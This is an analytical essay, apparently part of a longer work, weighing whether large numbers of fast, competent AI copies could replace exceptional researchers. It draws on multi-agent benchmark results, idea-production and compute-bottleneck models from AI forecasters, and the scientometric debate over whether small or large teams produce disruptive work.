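Teams with a coordinator raised the average score on financial analysis from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. Every kind of team did worse than one agent on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, and used its budget on messages. This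 division was unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Teams also did slightly worse on real software faults. The average change across all six sets of tasks was −0.3%, but results varied widely by task.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of reasoning turns a team uses, which grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with seven for one agent. They suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This matched 94% of the cases on two of the task sets, but the statistical term behind it failed their stricter checks. Their largest teams had nine agents, and the models are about a year old. Because the budget was fixed, the experiments test whether dividing a given amount of thinking helps, whereas someone with a million copies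 would be adding more.

In most later comparisons at equal budgets, teamwork alone added little. *PACE* (2026) pools 360 comparisons between teams and repeated samples from a single model, and the teams did better in only 24% of them. Half of a companion set of comparisons came from one study, so the sample is narrower than it looks, but excluding that study did not change the direction of the result. In one result from the collection, the advantage depended on how much serial reasoning the models could do. Teams beat a single agent when the models had only 100 tokens for reasoning, but the single agent led when they had 500 or more. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of planner, executor and critic only tied with one agent, even when the team had two to three times the computation.

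Teams seem to do better on long tasks that can be split into parts. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports that parallel agents cut the median time for long web tasks from 162 minutes to 110 and succeeded more often.

The best recent evidence that more copies help comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran agents built on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours on 12 hard tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, and a program scored every attempt. In these tests, agents did better when they shared discoveries in small teams. The best of ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on ten of the tasks. On one of these, writing a difficult mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. Ten teams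 of ten also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

Using more agents also partly made up for their being less able. The teams of ten cost the same as five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and did better than them on four of the eight tasks compared. This depended on an automatic scorer to pick the best attempt.

One of their experiments counts against the value of speed, at least for that model. On a machine-learning task, a lone agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours, the same total agent time, scored more than five points higher than one agent did in six hours. An agent running twice as fast would fit 12 hours of work into six, so if we ignore time spent waiting for code to run, doubling the number of agents helped more than doubling their speed.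 But this was a single task with a small model, and the agent had reached a plateau, like the Go-playing network in Yudkowsky's argument. A researcher who keeps learning can make use of 100 times more thinking time, even though this agent gained little from twice as much.

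## How do forecasters trade numbers and speed against ability?

Anyone who forecasts what a workforce of AI copies would achieve has to estimate how much the number of researchers, their speed and their ability each matter relative to the others. Economists have long had a formula for part of this, and AI forecasters have built on it. Many of their inputs are guesses, but the formulas show what someone must believe to expect a lot from competent copies.

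### The idea production function

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that most of these forecasts still use in some form. Let A be the level of technology in a field and L the number of researchers working on it. In one common version,

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β).

θ is a constant that depends on the units. β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. λ is the parallelisation exponent, the power that turns a number of researchers into effective research input. When λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress. When it is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41%, because people duplicate one another's work, spend time coordinating or wait for results.

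When the workforce is very large, the pace of research depends heavily on λ. The table leaves out β, so it shows the pace just after the workforce grows, before the problems get harder.

| λ | Increase in pace from 1,000 times the researchers | Increase in researchers needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 100 times |
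| 0.4 | 16 times | 316 times |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 2,154 times |

Forecasters usually give more credit for speed than for numbers. They assume that making every researcher think 50 times faster raises research input 50 times, because faster thinking requires no extra coordination. If input grows only with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), having 50 times as many raises it only as much as making everyone about seven times faster.

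λ is hard to measure because a field's history mostly reveals the ratio of λ to β. Suppose a field's workforce has doubled every ten years while progress has stayed steady. The earlier estimate that a workforce 1,000 times larger would make 61 years' worth of progress in its first year assumed that λ was 1. But the same history fits a λ of 0.5 if the problems have been getting harder half as fast, and then the first year would yield about 21 years' worth. With a λ of 0.3, it would yield about seven.

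Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They set λ to 1 in their main analysis, which attributes the whole decline in research productivity to β. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho later applied several statistical methods to software and other fields, and also focused on the ratio of λ to β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why forecasters care about this ratio. If AI does the research, a ratio above one could make progress accelerate explosively, while a ratio below one would make it gradually slow down. The evidence on whether the ratio is above or below one is mixed. Even with a precise value, a developer wouldn't know how much a sudden thousandfold increase in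 copies would help.

The values of λ that AI forecasters use therefore rest largely on judgement. They also describe human researchers, and copies might do better or worse. Adding copies doesn't lower average ability, the way hiring more people often does, but copies think more alike than people do and may duplicate more work.

The gains from adding researchers may also have a limit that no fixed λ can represent. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams may write the same paper, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of technological development have lacked a parameter for how well people can divide, coordinate and recombine work. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would multiply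 the pace of research by 1,000, and adding more would always help. But if even 1% of the work is serial, Amdahl's law limits the speedup on any one project to a factor of 100.

### Three imaginary companies

Some forecasters try to avoid estimating λ by appealing to intuitions about companies. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies that do the same total amount of computing. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia AI chip.

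| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Normal mix for a leading company that has grown fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

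AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI copies that think 50 times faster than people, so each does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its own year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects it to speed up progress by at least 10 times too, with a best guess of 20 times.

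Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but doubts that AutomatedCorp would be much faster than NormalCorp has to explain why better labour stops helping at roughly the level today's companies have reached. Greenblatt imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could ask the same question about a company like NormalCorp, and they would be wrong to conclude that human speed and talent would hardly help.

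He admits that the two steps may not be equivalent. Extra workers help less as a company grows, so he made SlowCorp's staff a fifth the size of NormalCorp's and AutomatedCorp's 50 times the size. This amounts to a λ of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. Having 50 times the staff therefore provides only about three times the research input, and most of AutomatedCorp's advantage must come from speed and ability. A commenter makes a similar point with a λ of 0.4, recalled from studies of software engineering and described as about the harshest value the commenter had heard of. At that value, 50 times the workers would help about as much as five times the speed.

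A week is also awkwardly short because people need time to get started. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks, but still expects the gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp to be larger than the gap between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. A company might also depend mainly on its few best people. If so, SlowCorp could do much worse than NormalCorp because it has lost them, while AutomatedCorp could do only a little better because it just has more of the kind of people NormalCorp already employed.

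Another possible difference is that NormalCorp has roughly the right balance of staff and chips. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without making researchers useless.

One commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the industry had adapted to that growth gradually. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for a normal training run, so it would do badly partly because today's methods don't suit it. A fairer comparison would be with a company whose methods had developed under those conditions. The commenter had no idea how fast it would be, but it would be less handicapped than SlowCorp, which weakens the case for a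 large gain at AutomatedCorp.

Another commenter accepted the general argument but preferred a tenfold speed-up to a 20-fold one. The commenter wrote that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find "the same 20 insights 50 times". Greenblatt had explicitly assumed that the copies would vary enough to avoid this, which is a large assumption given how similar language models' research ideas have been so far.

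Everyone in AutomatedCorp is among the best in the world, so it also can't show whether competent researchers can replace exceptional ones. A better test would be a company with SlowCorp's median staff and AutomatedCorp's numbers and speed. To guess how that company would do, we need to know how much ability matters.

### Turning ability into extra researchers

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, simulates a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more cognitive labour for research, which produces better AI, with the number of chips held fixed. The simulation treats labour as a single quantity, so he has to count a more able AI as a larger number of copies.

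He starts from data on how much a small increase in ability raises productivity today, and asks how many extra researchers would have the same effect. In an illustration he gave during an online discussion, either raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation or tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. This implies a λ of about 0.37. He then assumes that every further standard deviation of ability has the same effect.

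Two standard deviations of ability make progress 2.25 times as fast, and three make it about 3.4 times as fast. A researcher who could make progress ten times as fast would be 5.7 standard deviations better. If each standard deviation is equivalent to tripling the number of researchers, 5.7 are equivalent to having about 512 times as many.

Despite this calculation, Davidson doesn't believe that 512 competent copies can replace one genius. He writes that perhaps no number of average people working in parallel could produce the speed-up that a super-genius could. The calculation makes two unrealistic assumptions, that greater ability can be exchanged for more copies and that more copies go on helping without limit, and he hopes that their errors roughly cancel. They can cancel only if the extra "copies" represent better researchers. If they are actual copies of a competent researcher, nothing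 offsets the error of assuming that more copies help without limit.

Jones's equation also can't represent a discovery that competent people would never make. It has only one measure of technology, so a genius can appear in it only as someone who makes that number rise faster.

Davidson expects most of the progress in such a feedback loop to come from greater ability rather than from more copies or faster thinking. His preferred settings imply that ten times as much effective training compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in software) makes researchers' progress four times as fast. When he checked this against estimates of the gap between median and top researchers at AI companies, he got a speedup of only 2.2 times, which suggested to him that he might have given ability too much weight.

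Davidson thought there was a good argument that ability is worth more beyond the human range than within it. The most intelligent researcher in the world can find ideas that are easy for that person but were nearly impossible for everyone before, and no rival has already taken them. One could look for this effect by comparing the best person in a field with the tenth-best instead of the median. He guessed that this comparison would raise his estimate of what ability is worth.

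### What good taste is worth

The AI Futures Model, created by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, separates choosing experiments from running them. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better research taste gets more out of each one. Research effort is the number of experiments the company completes multiplied by its taste. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that someone with five times the taste gets five times as much value from the same computing power.

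The original version gives the best researcher in a thousand 3.7 times the taste of the median one. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53, almost the same as the 1.5 in Davidson's illustration. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Davidson picked his number to make a point.

Lifland told AXRP that the range between the median and the top came mostly from surveying people. A survey with 12 respondents also supports the assumption that each standard deviation is worth about the same within the human range. Respondents estimated the gap to the top from both the median and the 90th percentile, and the two estimates gave nearly equal gains per standard deviation. Twelve people's impressions are weak evidence, even about humans. A reader asked whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good, as the pattern implies. The reply was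 that the model includes limits that slow the growth of taste well above the human level.

The company's overall taste is the average across its staff, and AIs gradually replace everyone they surpass. Because taste is averaged, a single genius adds very little. In a company of 1,000 people whose taste follows the assumed curve, losing the best researcher would lower the average by about 0.25%, and replacing everyone with copies of the median researcher would lower it by only about 9%.

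The same reader objected that the top 0.3% of researchers surely contribute more than 3.7 times their share of the staff, because they set the direction for everyone else. One of the model's creators replied that they had meant to replace the average with something else but had run out of time. Doing it properly would require a separate experiment budget for each person or AI. The objection seems right, and it matters a great deal here because if one excellent person chooses the problems for a whole laboratory, replacing that person with a median copy affects everyone's work.

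Other estimates of the loss are much larger. In the discussion with Davidson, a reader drew on the survey for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same forecasters, to estimate that a company of only top researchers would be 2.5 times as productive as a real one and 6.25 times as productive as one of only median researchers. A real company would then be 2.5 times as productive as the all-median one. Since 6.25 is 2.5 squared, part of the estimate was probably assumed rather than taken from a survey answer.

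Greenblatt's table doesn't include a version of AutomatedCorp with only median researchers, but these numbers allow a rough guess about its speed. If AutomatedCorp is 20 times as fast as NormalCorp because of its top researchers, dividing by 3.7 or 6.25 suggests that the all-median version would be only about three to five times as fast as NormalCorp, even with the same 200,000 copies running at 50 times human speed. This estimate combines one person's guess with a few survey answers, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also describes the general pace of AI research, where median people already do most of the work, and not the chance of finding one particular idea.

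Estimates of the value of ability have risen slightly since then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Lifland raised his estimate of the top researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation of AI research taste, while Halstead used 4.35 and Kokotajlo stayed at 4. They also began to model the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it can use a software improvement. This delay somewhat slows the forecast progress after coding is fully automated, and extra researchers can't remove it just by having more ideas.

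In these forecasts, competent copies matter mostly because they help build AI with better taste, which is the indirect route to genius that Bostrom described. The model's creators ask whether taste can improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it can, improvements in taste alone could keep speeding up AI progress, without extra chips or better coding. A developer who uses only imitation to stay safe can't simply adopt this plan, because the better AI that the copies build may no longer imitate people.

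### Does computing power limit the gain?

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the copies. If a company already has more ideas than it can test, hiring a million more people to think of ideas may achieve very little.

Economists often represent this with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Measure experimental computing C and labour L relative to their present levels. The pace of progress is then

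(αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where α is the weight on computing and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is zero or above, enough labour can produce any pace at all. If ρ is negative, the term for labour shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ) unless the company gets more computing.

With equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 32 times the present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this value and gets a limit of about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs. The ceiling would be 5.7 times at −0.4 and 2 times at −1, so fairly small disagreements about ρ lead to very different forecasts.

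The AI Futures Model applies a formula of this kind to coding labour and experiments, with a ρ of about −0.16, and treats taste as a separate multiplier. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would speed up progress perhaps 15 times. Using that ceiling and the model's usual λ of 0.5, we calculate that researchers with median taste would need about 20,000 times as much coding labour to make up for a top researcher's 3.7-fold advantage.

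The result depends heavily on the ceiling, and the creators' 90% range for it is 2 to 201. If only the ceiling changed, raising it to 201 would reduce the required increase to about 170 times, while at 2 no amount of coding labour would be enough. Faster copies would need a smaller increase, because the discount for numbers doesn't apply to speed, but they would face the same ceiling. Better taste helps even after a company reaches the ceiling, because each experiment yields more.

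Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five AI researchers who worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. They imagined replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but worked 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. This is closer to the proposal than AutomatedCorp is, because the copies are no better than today's staff, although each company's stars would be copied too. The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run.

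The five interviewees disagreed about to what extent more thinking could reduce the need for experiments. Some expected large gains from copies that had read the whole literature, avoided misguided experiments and stopped failing ones early. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. The sample is small and probably biased, as all five came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and they answered before companies began to use AI agents widely in research.

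Critics of the bottleneck argument think that the CES formula fits history badly. One imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, an ordinary employee who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. With a ρ of −0.4, the formula implies that adding billions of superintelligences would speed up Bob's progress only a few times, yet the real industry already progresses far more than a few times faster than Bob would. The critic added that experimental computing had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two inputs were such poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should have been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips.

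Davidson found the historical objection fairly convincing and concluded that ρ must be closer to zero than −0.2 if the formula uses total computing. But he defended another version, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. If each experiment uses 1% of the computing needed to train a leading model, a company with ten times that much computing can run 1,000 of them. If its computing and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can still run only 1,000. By this measure, the supply of experiments has hardly grown, so the historical record isn't evidence that labour can easily replace them.

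The main disagreement is then whether small experiments teach researchers enough about large models. In the discussion of the three companies, a defender of the bottleneck view doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models or the use of human feedback by experimenting on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that may have been too weak for either to work. Another commenter noted that many ideas work in small tests and then fail at scale. The reply was that a strong version of this view would make all past progress irrelevant to larger future systems, yet researchers still use older inventions such as the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. A company could also build smaller models so that it could run more experiments at nearly full size. The reply included an estimate that aiming for a run about a thousand times smaller would give up a little over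 four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research then went much faster.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for computing in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they used total research computing, the two appeared to be good substitutes. When they adjusted for the growing size of the largest models, the two appeared to be strong complements, which would mean that extra researchers soon run out of experiments to work on. Four companies over a decade provide too little data to show which version is right. None of them has ever had hundreds of times as much labour without more chips, so any estimate of the effect of a million copies would be largely extrapolation, even if it fit their history well.

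## Do small teams or large teams make the breakthroughs?

Human scientists work in teams of one to several thousand people, and databases record tens of millions of their papers. We can expect more from a large workforce of copies if large teams make most of the discoveries that change a field. If one or two people usually make them, the extra copies may mainly add to the ordinary work. Two groups of researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these records, and in October 2026 they were still arguing about how to recognise a breakthrough.

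### Scoring a paper by what later papers cite

Citation counts don't separate breakthroughs from useful refinements, since either can be highly cited. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the disruption index, which also considers what else the citing papers cite. If later researchers cite a new paper but none of its references, it has apparently replaced the older work, whereas if they cite its references too, it has apparently built on that work without replacing it.

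For any given paper, N_F is the number of later papers that cite it and none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. The index is

(N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R).

It runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for a paper that entirely displaces it.

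For example, a paper might have a single reference. Eight later papers cite the paper but not the reference, two cite both, and five cite only the reference. The paper's score is (8 − 2)/15 = 0.4, which is clearly disruptive.

Now suppose the same paper had listed ten references. The same ten later papers cite it, but each has ten chances to share a reference with it, so perhaps four cite it alone and six also cite at least one of its references. Many more papers, say 40, cite one of the references but not the paper. The score becomes (4 − 6)/50 = −0.04, slightly on the developing side, although the discovery hasn't changed. Large teams tend to write longer reference lists, so the index could make them look less disruptive than they are.

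### The evidence for small teams

The best-known result comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Its index gives a paper a higher score when later papers cite it without also citing its references. As an illustration, it compares two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of self-organised criticality, a theory of how some systems move by themselves towards the point of sudden change. It scored 0.86 because most later papers cited it without its references. The other reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted in the 1920s. Although it contributed to a Nobel Prize, it scored −0.58 because later papers almost always cited it along with those predictions.

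Papers were less disruptive with each additional team member. Of single-author papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. But ten-author papers were more likely to be among the most cited. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, while large teams mostly built on recent successes. Small teams' papers also took longer to attract attention.

One possible explanation is that more original people prefer to work alone. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. In an early version of the paper, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they reported that nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained. This matters for a workforce of competent copies because it suggests that originality depends on how people organise their work as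 well as on how able they are.

The effect is smaller than it looks because Wu and colleagues mostly reported percentiles. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others. In Wu and colleagues' own figures, review articles average −0.0009 and the papers they review average 0.0008. That is almost no difference on a scale from −1 to 1, yet the two averages are 31 percentiles apart.

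### Reference lists and citation windows

Petersen and colleagues also argued that the index doesn't separate disruption from changes in how scientists cite. The average paper in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so the effect of longer reference lists can look like an effect of team size. When Petersen and colleagues accounted for this in 7.8 million articles, disruption rose slightly with team size instead of falling.

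In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu replied that the reversal came from counting citations for only five years. Small teams' papers often take a decade or more to get noticed, so a short window misses much of their influence. Using the same model, with its controls for reference length and citation count, they reproduced the positive effect of team size on disruption at five years, but it turned negative once the window reached about ten years. They also compared the five-year and 20-year scores of the same 676,831 papers from 2005, which is a good test because only the window differed. Only the 20-year scores favoured small teams.

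The analysis can be done in so many defensible ways that each side could choose one that suited it. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, therefore tried a set of plausible combinations of the disputed choices. They found that team size had a consistent negative effect on the index, but the effect was so small that they doubted it mattered in practice. That seems to be the fairest reading of the original index, though it doesn't settle whether the index measures the right thing.

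### The result in reverse

In an October 2026 preprint, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie argued that small teams' apparent advantage is largely an artefact of the index. They analysed 47,134,871 publications from before 2020, each with at least five references and one citation. The average score fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 entries, then levelled off near zero. To see how much of this fall was unrelated to disruption, they shuffled the citations so that papers kept roughly the same numbers of references and citations but cited mostly random work. About 85% of the fall remained.

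They then deleted references at random from the papers of larger teams until the reference lists had the same distribution of lengths as those of single-author papers. Before this balancing, scores fell with team size whether they counted citations for two years, 30 years or without limit. Afterwards, scores rose with team size in every case. This conflicts with Lin, Li and Wu, who also adjusted for the length of reference lists and found that long citation windows favoured small teams.

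Random deletion may overcorrect, however. Suppose a team's paper lists 30 references but builds on only one of them. Deleting half the references at random has an even chance of removing that predecessor. Later papers that cite both the team's paper and the predecessor may then count as citing only the team's paper, which makes it look more disruptive. A single-author paper that originally listed 15 references keeps its main predecessor. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and they call the exercise a diagnostic test, not an estimate of team size's effect.

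Their second approach, the one-reference disruption index, avoids deletion. It compares a paper with each of its references separately, using the same formula, and averages the results, so a longer reference list doesn't automatically lower the score. To save computation, they estimated this average from 30 random draws per paper.

To check that the new index picks out important work, they used six sets of papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. The last two columns give the chance that each index ranks a random recognised paper above a random ordinary one (guessing would score 0.50).

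| Recognised papers | Number tested | Original index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Test of Time awards in computer science | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards in medicine | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Turing Award | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Average disruption on the new index rises from 0.19 for papers with one author to 0.25 for papers with ten or more. Huang and Xie found the same trend in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

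### The reply

Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They returned to the Bose–Einstein condensate paper, which reported the effect in sodium soon after another group had achieved it in rubidium. Compared with the rubidium paper alone, it scores −0.59, as expected for work that extends an earlier discovery. But it also cites less famous papers on magnetic and optical traps, and compared with two of those it scores 0.89 and 0.96. Because the one-reference index weights every reference equally, the paper's overall score is 0.61, which would make it strongly disruptive.

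A paper gets a negative score against a reference only if more than half of the papers that cite it also cite that reference, so a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can't produce a negative score. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones raise the average score.

In the earlier example with ten references, suppose the original reference still scores 0.4. Each of the other nine is cited by one of the ten papers that cite the new paper and by four that don't, so it scores (9 − 1)/(9 + 1 + 4), or about 0.57. The average over all ten is about 0.55. Adding the nine references lowered the original index from 0.4 to −0.04 but raised the new one from 0.4 to 0.55.

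Lin, Yang and Wu found the same pattern in real data. Among papers by teams of the same size, the one-reference index rose with the length of the reference list. Huang and Xie had already reported that the index varies with this length, and they claim only to have removed the automatic penalty. Of 511 Nobel Prize papers, 107 were classed as developing earlier work under the original index, and 106 of those scored positive on the new index.

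The new index's success with prizewinning papers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lin and colleagues point out that a measure can pick out important papers without distinguishing those that displace earlier work from those that develop it. When they dropped the minus signs from the original index, its score on the Nobel test rose from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the new index. The new index's formula also tends to give high scores to heavily cited papers, and most prizewinning papers are heavily cited. A paper with 1,000 citations scores at least 0.9 against any reference with 50, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. Large teams' papers receive somewhat more citations on average, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.25 may partly reflect citation counts. Huang and Xie showed that reference counts alone could not explain their results on the six sets, but citation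 counts are a more obvious alternative explanation.

In their reply, Lin and colleagues compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Those with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% that most strongly develop earlier work. This supports the claim that large teams develop science, but the reply is also incomplete, because it doesn't show that small teams are more likely to produce the most disruptive work, which is the claim that matters for replacing genius.

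The two sides disagree even about simpler facts. Huang and Xie report that the original index falls steeply as reference lists lengthen, while Lin and colleagues see no consistent trend. Their samples differ, and the total fall Huang and Xie report is only about 0.0165 on a scale two units wide. The two sides also disagree about the size of Nobel Prize-winning teams. Wu and colleagues found that small, disruptive teams wrote an unusually large share of prizewinning papers. Huang and Xie calculated that prizewinning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same field and decade. A few very large collaborations could raise that average a lot, so the typical prizewinning team may be much smaller.

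Neither index gives a sound reason to prefer large or small teams. The original one shows at most a slight advantage for small teams, and the new one tends to score influential papers as disruptive. Larrègue and Gingras reject the whole approach in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026). Team size may also be the wrong thing to study. *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), a blog post, describes a preprint in which Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou analysed more than 14 million papers and concluded that the pattern of collaboration matters more than the number of collaborators. If they are right, this would help a developer, who can connect copies in any pattern.

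### Is science becoming less disruptive?

The same measurement problem affects a broader claim. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. The number of scientists grew enormously over the same period, so such a decline would fit the idea that adding researchers doesn't produce more breakthroughs.

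Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. Such entries are more common among older papers, which makes past science look more disruptive than it was. *Nature* published a version of this criticism in August 2026. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline.

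Park and his co-authors had already defended their finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), and *Nature* published their reply on the same day as the criticism. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that the decline remains large with the critics' own data and statistical model. Park and his co-authors add that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are items such as obituaries and book reviews, which aren't research and naturally have no references. Both accounts come from the researchers' own institutions. Even a real decline wouldn't show that growing numbers caused it, since problems may be getting harder.

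### When a field gets too large

A large workforce may also affect how readily a field takes up new ideas. James Evans, a co-author of the 2019 study of teams, and Johan Chu analysed 90 million papers for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They concluded that as a field's output grows, new papers gain attention less easily and established ideas become harder to challenge. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, by an immunologist, summarises their argument.

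A likely reason is that people can read only so much. When thousands of papers come out each year, researchers fall back on the famous ones, and an unfamiliar idea may not get enough readers to catch on. The data can't rule out the opposite explanation, that fields attract many researchers after their main ideas have settled. But if reading is the limit, a million copies that each publish their results for human scientists would make the problem much worse, because with 1,000 times as many papers and the same readers, each paper would get a thousandth of the attention on average.

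Copies can also read, so if each one reads as many papers as a human researcher does, the average paper keeps as many readers as before. But no copy could follow the whole field, so the copies would need some way to choose what to read. If they chose the most familiar or obvious work, as AI judges of research ideas have tended to do, they could neglect new ideas just as people do. A developer can reduce this problem by spreading copies across many fields, though that helps less when the goal is to solve one particular problem.

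### What can human teams tell us about copies?

Scientists choose their teams to suit their projects. An experiment at a particle accelerator needs hundreds of people, while someone with an odd theoretical idea may need nobody else, or find nobody willing to join. Comparing papers by the same scientist removes differences between people, but that scientist may still save strange ideas for solo papers and take on safer projects with a group. None of these studies assigned people to teams of different sizes, so a developer can't use them to predict what would happen if ten copies worked together on a problem instead of one.

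Human teams also bring together skills that no one member has alone. A biologist may need a statistician, but copies of one model all start with the same knowledge of both subjects, which removes one of the main reasons for forming a team. In the 2017 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues found that unusual combinations of fields became more common as teams grew to about eight or ten people, then less common. They suggested that distant ideas are more likely to come together in a few people's own experience than across a large group. If this carries over to models, a single copy might make such connections without colleagues, because it has been trained on text from every field. So far, though, models' research ideas have drawn on a narrower range than people's.

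Both indexes also score individual papers, but a developer needs to know how many breakthroughs a given number of copies will produce. Suppose 100 researchers either write one paper each or form ten teams that write one paper each. At the rates Wu and colleagues reported, the 100 solo papers would include 8.6 highly disruptive ones, and the ten team papers would include 0.14. If each solo paper took ten times as long as a team paper, the solo authors would still produce about six times as many highly disruptive papers as the teams in the same period. This calculation assumes that team size causes the difference in rates. Huang and Xie's result doesn't clearly favour large teams per person either, because a paper that scores 0.25 instead of 0.19 may have taken ten times as many people.

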